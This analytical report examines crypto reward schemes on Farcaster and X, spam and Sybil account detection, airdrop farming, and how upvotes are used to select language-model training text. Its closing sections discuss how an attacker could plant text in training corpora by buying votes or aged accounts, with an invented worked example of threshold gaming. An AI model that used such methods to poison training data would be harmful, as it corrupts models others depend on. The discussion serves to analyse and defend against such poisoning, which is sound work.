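|---|---|---|---|
| Tips in DEGEN | More | More | No clear change |
| Tips in HIGHER | More, with one exception in the earlier weeks | No clear change | No clear change |
| Tips in MOXIE | More | No clear change | No clear change |
| Tips in TN100X | No clear change | No gain | No clear change |
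| Tips in USDC | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| DEGEN scheme | More, with one exception in the earlier weeks | No clear change | Fewer |
| MOXIE scheme | More, but failed the check on earlier weeks | Failed the check on earlier weeks | Fewer |
| Official USDC payments | No clear change | More | Fewer |

Yang and colleagues conclude that most rewards increase the amount of content. Posts rose after five of the eight rewards, but only four of those results passed the check on earlier weeks. Some results are also fairly weak. With 81 comparisons and a 5 percent threshold, about four would look significant even if no reward had any effect, and the increase in likes after official payments was barely significant. The increase in posts under the DEGEN scheme was much clearer.

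People in the DEGEN scheme also received more replies, but the scheme itself may have produced some of them. Other users nominated posts by replying with an amount of DEGEN, so an author popular with nominators would collect replies that contained little else.

The researchers suggest that schemes paying in volatile crypto tokens encourage more posting than payments in USDC do. But DEGEN differed from the official payments in other ways that could each also explain the difference in posting. Its median recipient earned over a hundred times as much, other users chose the winners, and it ran a year earlier, when the platform was growing.

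Reposts fell under all three scoring schemes, the most consistent result in the table. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that people wrote for quick reactions instead of making things others would want to share. Since the estimates hold later activity constant, the fall could also mean that people posted more while their followers reposted no more than before.

### How many extra posts per payment?

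The study also asks whether people who were paid more often changed more. This part covers only users who received at least one reward, and its equation is

change in activity = α + β × log(number of rewards) + γ × earlier activity + error

For posts under the DEGEN scheme, β is 12.74, which the paper describes as about 13 additional weekly posts per reward. That is a misreading, because the equation uses the logarithm of the number of rewards, which rises by the same amount whenever the number doubles, whether from one to two or from ten to twenty.

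If the logarithm is natural, as is usual, going from one reward to two is associated with about 8.8 more posts a week (12.74 × 0.693), and going from ten to eleven with only 1.2 more. With a base-10 logarithm, the increase from one reward to two would be about 3.8 posts.

The same correction applies to the study's other large numbers. The study reports about 243 additional weekly followers for each official payment, but its equation implies 168 for going from one payment to two and 23 for going from ten to eleven. For reposts received, the coefficient of −30.27 implies a drop of 21 when payments go from one to two and about 3 when they go from ten to eleven.

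Even the corrected numbers don't show what the payments caused. MOXIE's formula counted posts and replies, so anyone who began posting more, for any reason, would be paid more often. The official payments went to people with high engagement, who were probably gaining followers already. This regression has no unpaid group to help distinguish whether payments increased activity or activity led to payments.

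The numbers also look too large compared with the rest of the study. In the matched comparison for DEGEN, users averaged roughly two to six posts a week, which is hard to reconcile with 13 extra posts per payment. The average recipient received only about two DEGEN payments in total, so the data include few people with ten or more.

The coefficients for tips are much smaller, at 1.57 for posts after DEGEN tips and 1.97 after HIGHER tips. Some of the significance marks also look wrong. The DEGEN figure has a standard error of 0.60, so chance alone would produce a result that large about once in a hundred times, but the table marks it as less than once in a thousand. The regression is best read as showing that people who were frequently paid also tended to become more active.

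### Are likes a sign of good text?

Yang and colleagues use likes and reposts to measure quality and don't examine the posts themselves. They acknowledge that both depend on who follows the author, when a post appears and what is fashionable that week. They also say that their estimates may miss improvements in how informative or original posts are, and that four weeks is too short to catch content that people discover slowly.

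Likes are an even weaker measure of a post's value as training data. A reply that explains a software fault to one person could be excellent training text and get a single like, while a joke about a coin could get hundreds. The two rewards that brought more likes, DEGEN tips and the official payments, also brought more followers, and a larger audience can produce more likes even if the writing doesn't change. The adjustment for other activity should remove some of this effect, but a count of new followers doesn't show how many of them read the posts.

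Some of the likes came from bots. In February 2025, the month the official engagement-based payments began, the pseudonymous fraud investigator ZachXBT reported large numbers of automated likes and reposts. Warpcast, then the name of the team behind Farcaster's main app, looked into one of the accounts he had flagged. The account was less than three weeks old and had made many posts and reactions in a short burst.

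The study gives fairly good evidence that some rewards led people to post more. It doesn't show whether the extra posts were repetitive, false, machine-written or good. The fall in reposts and the extra likes don't establish whether paid posts were better or worse.

### Do several schemes work better than one?

Yang and colleagues argue that having many reward schemes reduces the effect of each one's faults, because a person shut out of one may earn from another. For example, first-time recipients made up 7.6 percent of the people MOXIE paid in an average week, but 48 percent of those who received the official payments. MOXIE distributed rewards very unequally, but part of them went to followers as tips, which were spread more evenly.

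The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone receives the same amount, to 1, when one person receives everything. It was 0.92 for MOXIE's main payments and 0.72 for the tips. Across all the rewards, it ranged from 0.72 to 0.94, compared with about 0.99 in an earlier study of Steemit.

A failed reward scheme also does less damage when it isn't the platform's whole economy. The developers of another crypto token, FARTHER, ended its rewards in August 2024 because small groups of users were passing rewards to each other and selling them immediately. Farcaster kept running, but a similar failure of Steemit's only currency would have hurt every author on that site.

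The evidence that the schemes helped each other is weaker. The three large ones ran one after another, so for most of the period a user could join only one of them, alongside tipping. Only 2,511 people ever received all three types of reward (tips, payments from a developer's scheme and official payments). The comparison of newcomers is also uneven, because nearly every recipient is new when a scheme begins. DEGEN's share of first-time recipients peaked at 59 percent in April 2024 and fell to about 16 percent by June and July. MOXIE's average covers about 30 weeks, whereas the official payments had run for only about three months.

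Yang and colleagues expect the size of the effects to differ on platforms whose users care less about cryptocurrency. They don't think having a variety of reward schemes is enough to improve content, since most schemes rewarded the same things even without coordination. They recommend delaying payment until it is clear whether a post has lasted, and changing the scoring formula regularly so that people can't learn to exploit it.

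### Spam labels

Farcaster can't stop someone from opening an account, but apps can choose whose posts to show. By January 2025 the Warpcast team was publishing a file that gave each account number a spam label, which was a prediction about future behaviour. On 30 January the file listed 242,780 accounts as likely to be spammy, 198,138 as possibly spammy and 43,778 as unlikely to be. Only half the accounts were in the "likely" group, but users quickly worked out that the first two groups together made up 91 percent and took this to mean that nearly everyone was a spammer.

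Warpcast defined spam as deliberately causing notifications that benefit the sender and annoy the recipients, for example by posting generic chatbot replies or following accounts in bulk. This definition didn't cover all bad writing. Warpcast's model used an account's history, connections and message content, and whether other users had muted or blocked it. The team said that many bots were not spammy and many humans were. It was vague about the exact criteria so that spammers couldn't learn to avoid them.

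That secrecy was hard on people who thought their labels were wrong. According to users, a bad label hid someone's replies from people who didn't follow them and disqualified them from the weekly payments. One user found 36 accounts that seemed wrongly labelled, and another said three people they had brought to Farcaster left because of the labels. Some suspected that non-native English speakers had been labelled because they used ChatGPT to correct their writing. The team accepted reports of mistakes, but a labelled user had trouble getting its attention because the label hid their messages. It is unclear how common these mistakes were because there are no published error rates.

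Spam labels, rather than the money, could also explain some of the extra likes that Yang and colleagues found among users who received official payments. The study did not match users on these labels, so some unpaid users in the comparison may have been unpaid because of a bad label, which would also have made their posts harder to see.

### Neynar's account scores

Neynar offers a finer measure, a score from 0 to 1 for every account, with new accounts starting at 0.5. According to Neynar (2025), staff first assemble a set of accounts that already have scores, based on public signals and activity on Farcaster and on blockchains. A machine-learning model learns to predict those scores, then scores all other accounts. Neynar recalculates most scores weekly, but it updates those of accounts less than 30 days old hourly because apps may block newcomers with low scores.

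Neynar checks the model by measuring how far its predictions are from the assigned scores, including for accounts left out of training. This tests whether the model reproduces Neynar's judgement, but not whether that judgement is right. Neynar keeps the method secret for the same reason Warpcast did, and people have a strong incentive to game the score because apps use it to decide who receives crypto tokens. Neynar also stresses that the score doesn't measure whether an account is human, and several AI agents have high scores while some people have low ones.

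Both measures are easy to use when building a training set. Every post carries an account number, so a developer can look up each account's score and remove everything written by low-scoring accounts. This would probably remove a good deal of bulk spam that a filter looking at one post at a time would miss, because a generic reply looks harmless on its own, even if the same account has sent it to five hundred people.

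But these tools rate accounts rather than the individual posts that would go into a training set. Accounts with good labels also wrote "100 $DEGEN", and badly labelled ones may have written useful answers. Neynar's starting data exclude opinions about what posts say, so a polite account that posts false claims could score well. Posts by highly rated AI agents would also stay in the data, which matters to anyone trying to limit machine-written text. An attacker could behave well for a few months before planting text, or buy an account with a good label, as one user jokingly advised people with bad labels to do.

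Keeping only the "unlikely" accounts would discard 91 percent of labelled accounts, though perhaps a much smaller share of the posts. Neither Warpcast nor Neynar designed its tool for cleaning training data, and neither has published a test of whether filtering with it improves a language model.

### Who runs Farcaster now

Neynar took over from Farcaster's original company, Merkle Manufactory, in January 2026. Rish and Manan's *Neynar is acquiring Farcaster* (2026) said Neynar would maintain the network, run the main app and operate Clanker, with no immediate changes to any of them. Merkle's co-founder Dan Romero said Merkle would return the $180 million it had raised from investors (Bloomberg, *Crypto Social Platform To Repay $180 Million to Venture Backers*, 2026) and that Farcaster would keep operating (The Block, *Farcaster to repay $180 million to venture backers*, 2026).

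Fortune (2026) was harsher, describing the sale as a face-saving exit from a network whose audience was mostly bots and investors. The available counts don't show whether that description of the audience is right. Daily active accounts peaked at 73,180 in July 2024 and then levelled off at about 42,000, but those figures include any bots that posted. By October 2026 Neynar was advertising a network of more than 2.6 million accounts, up from about 1.06 million registered in April 2025, but registering an account costs little and doesn't show that anyone is posting.

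It is unclear whether the weekly USDC payments continue. Rish and Manan's announcement didn't mention them. Ye and colleagues described them as current in October 2026, but their payment data end in May 2025. The DEGEN and MOXIE schemes in the study had stopped before then. Users can still tip each other in crypto tokens without Neynar's help, and any developer can still start a new scheme.

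## Airdrop farming and paid posts on X

Farcaster's spam labels are guesses about accounts, because the network's records don't show how many people are behind them. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) showed that open networks in general have this problem. It allows one person to run many accounts and collect crypto tokens meant for many people, a practice called airdrop farming.

### Why an open network can't count people

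Douceur, a researcher at Microsoft, considered a network whose members know each other only through messages, so they can't see who is behind an identity. If no trusted authority certifies that each identity belongs to someone different, a member can either test a new identity directly or rely on identities it has already accepted to vouch for it.

A direct test must require something one party couldn't do while posing as two, such as solving two hard puzzles in a limited time. Douceur proved that anyone with ρ times the resources of the weakest acceptable member can pass as ρ members. If a cheap phone must be able to pass, a server with a thousand times the phone's power can pose as a thousand phones. Everyone also has to take the test at the same moment. Otherwise one machine can pass it, free up its resources and take it again under another name, repeatedly.

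Vouching has similar weaknesses. Suppose a network admits anyone whom ten existing members vouch for. A group that controls ten accepted identities can then admit as many fakes as it wants. If the members don't coordinate when they run their tests, even one cheat with a weak computer can show a different name to each group of ten. In a network with 1,000 honest members, the cheat can get 100 identities this way.

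A network without a central authority can rule out Sybil attacks only if its members have nearly equal resources, it tests them all at the same time, and more members vouch for each newcomer than there are cheats. Douceur considered these conditions unrealistic for any large system.

He was writing about networks that store copies of a file on several computers, which protects the file only if the computers have different owners. The result also applies to posting platforms, because an account there is also just a key that signs messages. A platform can still make each fake identity cost something, but whether that deters anyone depends on how much an account can earn.

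### When a farm makes money

Running extra accounts is profitable if, for each account,

expected reward > cost of the account + cost of its activity + expected loss from detection

Suppose a platform plans to give $10 in crypto tokens to every account that has written 50 posts. Opening an account costs $1. The platform catches half of all fake accounts before it pays them, so a farmer running fake accounts loses an expected $5 per account to detection. The farmer can pay people 20 cents to write each post or have a chatbot write it for a tenth of a cent. All these numbers are invented.

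| Per account | Posts written by people | Posts written by a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Reward if not caught | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| Opening the account | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Writing 50 posts | $10.00 | $0.05 |
| Expected loss from detection | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Expected profit | −$6.00 | $3.95 |

With paid writers, the farm would lose money even if the platform never caught anyone, because an account costs $11 to run and earns at most $10. With a chatbot, a thousand accounts bring in an expected $3,950, and the platform would have to catch nearly 90 percent of them to make the farm unprofitable. The platform therefore has to rely on detection or the price of an account for the protection that the effort of writing provided before chatbots.

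Raising the price is simple, and in this example a fee of just under $5 would stop the farm, but honest newcomers would have to pay it too. Platforms could also stop paying per account. Steemit did this by weighting votes by stake, but that let rich users decide what everyone else earned.

People may farm a platform that has promised no reward, because even a one-in-five chance of a $50 airdrop is worth $10 on average. *Airdrops* (Messias, Yaish and Livshits, 2023), a study of nine large airdrops, found that platforms without a current airdrop also attracted users who hoped for one later.

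### Paying people to send money in a circle

The clearest measurements of what happens when activity is almost free come from blockchains that carry payments. In *Revisiting Transactional Statistics of High-scalability Blockchains*, Perez, Xu and Livshits (2020) downloaded every block produced from October 2019 to April 2020 on EOS, Tezos and the XRP Ledger, three networks designed to handle far more transactions than Bitcoin. The EOS data alone contained 631 million transactions. To find out what these were for, the researchers hand-labelled the 100 busiest EOS programs, which accounted for more than 99 percent of the network's traffic.

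On 1 November 2019, a project called EIDOS began an unusual airdrop on the EOS network. Anyone could send its program any amount of the network's currency, also called EOS. The program immediately sent the money back, along with 0.01 percent of the EIDOS tokens it still held. Users could sell those tokens on an exchange. EOS charged no transaction fees, only rent for processing time, so anyone who had rented some could repeat the process at no extra cost until that time ran out.

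Transactions on the network rose more than tenfold. The airdrop accounted for about 95.5 percent of the traffic over the seven months, according to detailed counts by Perez and colleagues, although their paper gives the figure as 96 percent in one place and 95 percent in another.

That percentage counts actions, the individual steps inside a transaction. There were about 14 actions per transaction, and *XBlock-EOS* (2020), a dataset built from the same blockchain, helps explain why. EIDOS paid users based on how many transfers they made, not their size, so many users packed a series of 0.0001 EOS transfers into a single transaction. *An Empirical Analysis of EOS Blockchain* (2025) puts the airdrop's share at about 80 percent of transactions, using data that end in November 2019. The difference may come from the shorter period or from counting transactions instead of actions.

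The price of processing time on EOS soon rose by 10,000 percent. The network normally lets people use more than they have paid for, but not when it is congested, so people playing games on it had to lock up money to continue. Partly because of the hostile tone of the project's messages, Perez and colleagues suspect that the creator of EIDOS wanted to clog the network. Participants didn't need to share that aim. *Understanding the Evolution of Blockchain Ecosystems* (2021) found that they became more specialised over time, as one would expect if casual users dropped out and people with dedicated software stayed.

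On the other two networks, much of the activity that might look like spam was normal. On Tezos, 76 percent of operations helped the network agree on new blocks, and the researchers found no spam attack. On the XRP Ledger, more than 94 percent of transactions carried no economic value, but most of these were offers to trade that nobody accepted, which are normal on an exchange. The share without value was still about 94 percent in the last three months of the study, after a wave of spam payments had ended.

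The spam on the XRP Ledger doesn't fit the farmer's inequality. In October 2019 one new account opened 5,020 others within a week, funding them with XRP worth about $250,000. They sent each other worthless IOUs and paid a fee each time. Binance, a large exchange, blamed network congestion for temporary withdrawal problems. Perez and colleagues couldn't work out how the sender benefited. A defence that only makes farming unprofitable will not stop someone who is willing to lose money, possibly to poison a model.

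None of this activity involved writing, so the EOS percentages can't be used to estimate how much junk text a reward would produce. Writing even a barely plausible post takes more effort than transferring 0.0001 EOS, though chatbots have reduced the difference since 2020.

Perez and colleagues describe a dilemma over blockchain transaction fees. EOS charged none and the XRP Ledger very little, and both filled with spam. Ethereum let demand set its fees, which rose tenfold and priced out ordinary users. A posting platform faces the same choice, but people are probably less willing to pay for a comment than for a bank transfer.

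### Sybil accounts in airdrops

Projects gave away crypto tokens worth $4.56 billion in airdrops in 2023, according to Messias and colleagues. Most projects want to attract people who will keep using their service. To see whether airdrops do this, the researchers followed the tokens from nine of them and checked whether recipients' first transfer went to an exchange, which usually means a sale. In that first transfer, recipients sent exchanges 65.75 percent of the tokens from Lido, 58.67 percent from 1inch and 48.21 percent from Optimism.

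The researchers blame these quick sales mostly on farmers. That is plausible, but honest users may also prefer dollars to free tokens. The Lido figure comes from only 516 claims, so a few large recipients could account for much of it. The selling rates are therefore better evidence that airdrops fail to keep users than that the recipients were fake.

The same study provides direct evidence of Sybil accounts. In July 2023, a farmer used more than 20,000 accounts on ZKsync, a network for cheaper Ethereum transactions, hoping to qualify for its coming airdrop. The farmer set up a fake exchange, kept its code secret and staged a fake airdrop there, which gave the accounts something to do. The authors did some of the research while at Matter Labs, the company that develops ZKsync, so they knew the network well but weren't entirely independent of it. The case covers only one farm and doesn't show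 what share of ZKsync's users were fake.

Investigators usually find such farms by looking for accounts that behave alike. *Fighting Sybils in Airdrops* (2022) groups accounts that used the same services in similar ways, then looks for regular transfers of money among them. Transfers are a useful clue because a farmer has to fund all the accounts. The paper tests the method on data from an airdrop by Hop Protocol, a service for moving coins between networks. But Messias and colleagues call detection an arms race, since farmers use software that imitates ordinary users.

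Bots' share of a platform can also look very different depending on whether one counts accounts or activity. *Characterizing EOSIO Blockchain* (2020) flagged 381,008 accounts on EOS as bot-like, or 30.75 percent of the total. Those accounts made just over 192 million of the more than 3 billion transactions in the dataset, or roughly 6 percent. On a posting platform, fake accounts could likewise be a large share of all accounts but write a much smaller share of the text, or the reverse if they post often.

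LayerZero, a company whose software connects blockchains, asked farmers to turn themselves in. Anyone who reported their own Sybil accounts could keep 15 percent of the crypto tokens those accounts would have received. A farmer who cares only about the average payout should accept if the chance of getting caught is above 85 percent. The offer probably worked best on careless farmers who expected to lose everything. It also promised them a small profit if their costs were low enough, so it did little to deter them from trying again elsewhere.

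### How Kaito paid for posts

By early 2025 several companies were also paying people in cryptocurrency to post on X, which is not an open network. This practice was called InfoFi, short for "information finance". The best known of these companies was Kaito, which awarded points called Yaps.

Users connected their X account and a cryptocurrency wallet, and Kaito used an AI tool to decide whether their posts deserved points. According to Blockworks' *Yap-to-earn takes over Twitter*, an account's standing also depended partly on how many influential accounts followed it. Lombard, a crypto project that paid for posts, explains in its guide *Kaito Yappers* that the score depended on how much relevant content someone wrote, how much meaningful engagement it received, and how original and deep it was. Lumiterra, another project that paid for posts, told users that a post might earn nothing without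 enough engagement from accounts that Kaito considered reputable.

The points had value because they put people on public leaderboards, and projects paid those near the top. Kaia, for example, offered $100,000 worth of its own crypto token for posts about Kaia. Kaito also gave away its own crypto token in February 2025. A project's leaderboard measured how much attention someone had attracted to that project, so the scheme was more like an advertising market than a writing prize. Kaia had little reason to pay for a well-argued post advising people to avoid it, even though such a post might have been more useful to readers.

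Kaito's leaderboard was fairly well protected against farming compared with a flat payment for every 50 posts. A new account with no followers would earn little, so a useful account cost well above the price of registering one. But in July 2025 Kaito's founder, Yu Hu, admitted that the leaderboard had "swayed too far into allowing noise and farming", as blocmates' *Kaito AI Just Declared War on Bots and Low-Effort Content* (2025) reported. Hu blamed AI tools and the way X pays users. Kaito set a minimum reputation for joining the leaderboards and added penalties for manipulation.

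Some of the people posting for money were real but had little interest in the projects. CommunityOne's *The Reality of Crypto Kaito and the Future of Infofi* estimated that 30 to 80 percent of the top 20 creators in almost every active campaign were "mercenary". They wrote about 12 posts a month during a campaign, while a project's regular members wrote about one extra post. CommunityOne is a vendor criticising Kaito's approach, and it doesn't explain how it identified mercenaries, so these figures are only a rough guide. If they are roughly right, the rewards mostly bought posts from people who would otherwise have written about something else.

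### Seven million posts in a day

On 10 January 2026, Ki Young Ju, the founder of the data company CryptoQuant, wrote that bots had generated 7,754,367 posts on X the day before, an increase of 1,224 percent, which implies a normal level of about 586,000. Live Bitcoin News reported that the count covered posts containing the word "crypto". Ju blamed the bot posts for X's algorithm hiding posts about cryptocurrency, and complained that X was punishing real people instead of dealing with the bots.

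In his post, Ju doesn't say how he told bots from people or what period he used for comparison, and he doesn't mention reward schemes. Spirkovski attributed the spike to these schemes a few days later in *X Bans InfoFi Apps as Kaito Sunsets Yaps, Pivots to Creator Platform*, but the timing makes this doubtful. Kaito had already been awarding points for about a year, so its scheme doesn't explain why activity would jump thirteenfold in a single day. The schemes may have contributed to the ordinary level of spam while something else, such as a scam campaign, caused the spike.

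On 15 January, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced that X would no longer allow apps that reward people for posting, and that it had already revoked their access to its API, the interface through which outside software reads and writes posts. Bier cited "a tremendous amount of AI slop & reply spam", according to The Block's *Kaito token plummets after X revises API policies* (2026). He expected things to improve once the bots' operators realised that nobody was paying them, and offered to help the apps' developers move their business to Threads and Bluesky.

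The OECD's *X Bans AI-Driven InfoFi Apps After Spam Crisis, Causing Crypto Token Crash* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, says the apps used AI to generate spam. Bier instead complained that the apps paid users, some of whom posted machine-written text. Kaito used its own AI to score the posts. A similar scheme can therefore lead to large amounts of chatbot text even if its operator generates none of it.

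Kaito ended Yaps and its paid leaderboards the same day, and Kaito's crypto token lost about 15 percent of its value within hours. The company said it would launch Kaito Studio, which would work more like an ordinary marketing agency, with tiers of creators. Cookie DAO closed a similar product called Snaps, and Xeet, another scheme, stopped all its campaigns, according to Unchained.

### The case for the schemes

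In early 2025, Bankless described the idea behind InfoFi as letting markets, instead of a platform's algorithm, decide who gets attention. The implied complaint about social media is reasonable. X's ranking system is also open to manipulation, and people whose posts keep users there don't necessarily get paid. A scheme that rewarded careful research could in principle have improved what people read.

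Hu said in defence that Kaito had spent the previous year trying stricter eligibility rules, higher thresholds, filters based on social and blockchain activity, and different ways of paying. But spam persisted across the wider crypto community, Hu said, because rival schemes had weaker thresholds or none, and X kept changing its algorithm.

If Kaito makes farming unprofitable and a rival doesn't, farmers move to the rival and X's users see the same junk. No single scheme then gains much from being strict, even if all of them would be better off with strict rules. Protos' *Nikita Bier causes collapse of crypto InfoFi* quotes Hu's conclusion, after talking to X, that a "fully permissionless distribution system is no longer viable". Hu had commercial reasons to agree with the company that controlled access to his product, but Kaito had also spent a year trying to make such a system work.

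### Did the ban reduce spam?

There seems to be no independent count of spam on X before and after the ban, but Bier's statements suggest that the problem continued. In March 2026, Bier predicted that the financial incentive to spam would fall enormously within 30 days and soon become negative. On 5 April, Bier said that no technology could ever fix spam replies to crypto accounts, because 80 percent of crypto was bots. Okoth (2026) reported the April statement in *80% of Crypto Is Bots*, along with X's removal of 1.7 million bot accounts over the preceding year.

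Bier gave no source for the 80 percent, and it is unclear whether he meant accounts, posts or trading, so the figure is best read as a sign of frustration. Still, he is X's head of product, and he was describing reply spam as unsolved almost three months after the ban, so cutting off the reward apps was evidently not enough. Spammers have other ways to make money on X, such as scams and the platform's payments to popular accounts. In the farmer's inequality, the ban removed one source of reward but left the low cost of writing unchanged.

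Even a good count of crypto posts would be hard to interpret because interest in cryptocurrency was already falling. The Defiant quoted the data company Santiment as saying that social media mentions of cryptocurrency had declined since Bitcoin's peak in October 2025. A drop in crypto posts after January could therefore reflect investors losing interest as much as bots no longer being paid.

Since November 2024, X's terms of service have allowed it to use posts to train AI models, including generative ones. The terms don't specify which posts X uses or whether it removes spam first. If X does filter spam, it can use information that outsiders don't have, such as which accounts shared a phone number or IP address and which had connected to a reward app.

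### Who could do the same on an open network?

X could end Kaito's scheme in a day because Kaito needed X's permission to read the posts it scored. On a permissionless platform, anyone can copy the posts from a node, calculate a leaderboard and send crypto tokens to the winners' wallets. The company behind the main app can hide the posts from its own users, but it can't stop the payments.

Bier's remark about Bluesky was probably a joke, but reward schemes could practically move there. A scheme could read Bluesky's public stream without a developer account, and Bluesky couldn't easily stop it from paying people for their posts.

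Central control has only a limited advantage, however. X has an owner, private data about its users and the power to delete any account, but it still couldn't get rid of its bots. Its control let it quickly stop a particular kind of payment. It also let X close stricter schemes along with lax ones and leave developers with no one else to appeal to, which is part of why people build open networks.

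### One account per person

Under Douceur's result, the only complete solution is an authority that gives each person exactly one identity. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* found that this was the most commonly cited solution, and that about half of the surveyed papers either proposed such an authority or stated the problem without solving it. The survey notes that the authority must ensure nobody gets two identities, and that Douceur didn't explain how.

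Proof of personhood systems try to limit each person to one account. A service might check a passport, scan a face or an iris, or have people meet in person. It then issues a credential, and a platform accepts one account per credential. With suitable cryptography, users can prove that they hold a valid credential without revealing their names, so they can still post under pseudonyms.

Checking identity with iris scans or passports has considerable drawbacks even if it works perfectly. Someone has to pay for the checks, and people without documents or a nearby scanner can't join. A database of irises or passports is a serious liability if it leaks. The service that issues credentials can also refuse them, so everyone needs its approval to use a supposedly permissionless platform. Using several services reduces that power, but a person may then get a credential from each unless the services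 compare records.

A platform that verifies that each account belongs to a different person can limit rewards per person. The person with 20,000 accounts on ZKsync would have needed 20,000 people or successful forgeries. Instead of just paying the registration price for each account, a farmer would have to pay what it takes to persuade someone to hand over a verified one.

That price may be low. Suppose someone who doesn't use the platform will rent out their account for $3. With the earlier numbers, a chatbot-run account still makes an expected profit of $1.95 after $3 for rent, 5 cents for posts and $5 for the risk of detection. If the platform trusts verified accounts and therefore catches only a fifth of the fake ones, the expected loss from detection falls to $2 and the profit rises to $4.95. The farm would then earn more per account than it did before anyone was verified. The supply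 of willing people limits the farm's size, and rents should rise as farmers compete for accounts, but higher rents mainly move some of the profit from farmers to account owners.

Rental is hard to prevent because a check establishes who opened an account, not who is using it. Repeating the check every month would make a sale less useful, since the buyer would need the seller to come back. It would do less against rental, where the owner has a reason to cooperate, and it would annoy honest users. Having everyone verify at the same moment, as Douceur's analysis suggests, stops one person from passing as two but doesn't stop that person from giving away the key later.

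X has been preparing a limited version of such a check. According to Okoth, it planned to automatically lock accounts that post about cryptocurrency for the first time until their owners verify their identity. This would burden only a small group of users, but it wouldn't lock established accounts that have posted about crypto before, which gives farmers a reason to buy them.

A label showing that a verified person owns an account would help someone assembling training data estimate how many people hold an opinion, because a hundred verified accounts are more likely than a hundred unverified ones to belong to a hundred people. The label would be easy to overrate, though. Kaito's "mercenary" creators may well have been real people with one account each, and a verified person can paste in chatbot text as easily as anyone else. A poisoner who needs only one account could verify their own.

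## Votes as a signal for choosing training text

Votes affect which posts readers see and, on some platforms, who gets paid. Developers have also used them to choose training text for language models. The effect of bought votes on a model therefore depends on how developers use votes, and that use has changed since 2019.

### Three points of karma

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, by Radford, Wu and colleagues, describes how they gathered varied text to train GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They found that much of Common Crawl was unintelligible, and checking pages by hand would have cost too much. Instead, they collected pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three karma, the site's measure of upvotes minus downvotes. The resulting collection, WebText, started from 45 million links and contained just over 8 million documents after cleaning. OpenAI's *Better language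 models and their implications* (2019) describes karma as a rough sign that other users had found a link interesting, "whether educational or funny".

WebText included pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three karma, which a handful of Sybil accounts could supply. People also voted on the post and may not have opened the linked page. But WebText included no links from after December 2017, and OpenAI didn't announce the rule until February 2019, so an attacker would have had to guess it. Anyone who has reused the rule since then has lacked that protection.

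Other dataset builders applied score cut-offs to the text of Reddit posts. *TuringAdvice* (2020) assembled 616,000 pieces of advice, excluding any that scored below 10 or below a tenth of the top reply's score. *Dolma* (2024), an open pretraining corpus, dropped comments with fewer than three votes, partly because low scores are more common in emotionally charged exchanges.

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (2022) turns votes into comparisons for fine-tuning. It pairs two replies to the same Reddit post and treats the higher-scoring one as better only if it is also newer, because older replies have had more time to collect votes. This rule makes sense for honest votes, but it doesn't help if someone buys votes for the newer reply.

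### From votes to classifiers

*DataComp-LM* (2024), a comparison of ways to build training sets, used votes less directly. Its researchers trained a small classifier on about 400,000 documents. Half were ordinary web pages, which served as examples of poor text. The good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a set of machine-written answers to instructions, and from high-scoring posts on Explain Like I'm Five (ELI5), a Reddit forum for simple explanations. The researchers then scored the crawled pages with the classifier and kept the top 10 percent.

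A model with 7 billion parameters trained on those pages scored 41.0 on the project's main set of tests. The score was 34.7 when the good examples came from OpenWebText2, an open imitation of WebText. So a filter based on upvoted answers did much better than one based on upvoted links. This doesn't show that the votes made the difference, because the examples also differed in format and many were machine-written. To isolate the effect of the votes, someone would have to train the same classifier on low-scoring ELI5 answers and compare the results.

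The method is still in use. *GneissWeb* (2025), the IBM project whose labels Common Crawl distributes, uses this classifier and one other. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) tested another version, and *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) includes the original in its description of current methods.

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes in unusual detail how the Allen Institute for AI built the model. The classifier used for its training set, Dolma 3, was also trained on ELI5 and OpenHermes, along with two collections of chatbot conversations. The builders sorted web pages into 24 topics and 20 levels of quality. In one example, they discard the bottom 40 percent of pages and repeat the top 5 percent seven times, so a high score can increase a page's influence on the model as well as get it included.

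Olmo 3 also trains on Reddit text in a stage after the main pretraining. A language model rewrote threads from academically relevant forums as multiple-choice questions, which make up 5.9 billion of that stage's 100 billion text tokens.

Votes therefore still matter in these open projects, mostly because votes on ELI5 helped define good writing for a classifier that scores billions of other pages. The classifier does not use a Steemit post's own votes. Olmo 3's ELI5 answers come from a dataset published in 2019, so buying votes today cannot change them. Commercial developers publish much less about their filters, and some may use votes directly.

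### What a threshold lets in

Someone who copies posts from a node also gets their votes and payouts, and may be tempted to use these to choose training text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a platform has 10,000 posts and the fraction earning at least *t* dollars from free votes is 1 ÷ (1 + *t*). Half the posts then earn at least $1, a fifth at least $4 and a tenth at least $9. The writers of 1,000 posts also buy votes that add $10 to each post's payout, and these posts are otherwise as popular as the rest.

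Some bought votes make no difference because the post would have passed anyway. The share of kept posts that owe their place to payment is

share = *L* ÷ (*F* + *L*)

where *F* is the number that would pass on free votes alone and *L* is the number that pass only because of a purchase.

| Minimum payout | Pass on free votes (*F*) | Pass only because of payment (*L*) | Share owed to payment |
|---|---|---|---|
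| $1 | 5,000 | 500 | 9.1% |
| $4 | 2,000 | 800 | 28.6% |
| $9 | 1,000 | 900 | 47.4% |
| $19 | 500 | 50 | 9.1% |
| $49 | 200 | 5 | 2.4% |

At a $9 threshold, all 1,000 promoted posts pass, and 900 of them wouldn't have passed otherwise. At $19, a $10 purchase helps only posts that had already earned at least $9. A strict threshold therefore offers protection only if buyers don't adjust. If they learn of the $19 threshold and buy $20 of votes each, 950 posts get in and the share rises to 65.5 percent. With a $49 threshold and $50 purchases, the share reaches 83 percent, because so few posts pass without bought votes.

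Most people who buy votes want money or readers and don't care about a corpus builder's threshold, but a poisoner would. The example also leaves out the shared reward pool, in which bought votes reduce everyone else's payout and push some honest posts below the threshold. Li and Palanisamy measured vote buying on Steemit, but they counted payments rather than posts, so their figures can't replace the invented 10 percent. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) points out that planted text must also survive the rest of the builder's processing.

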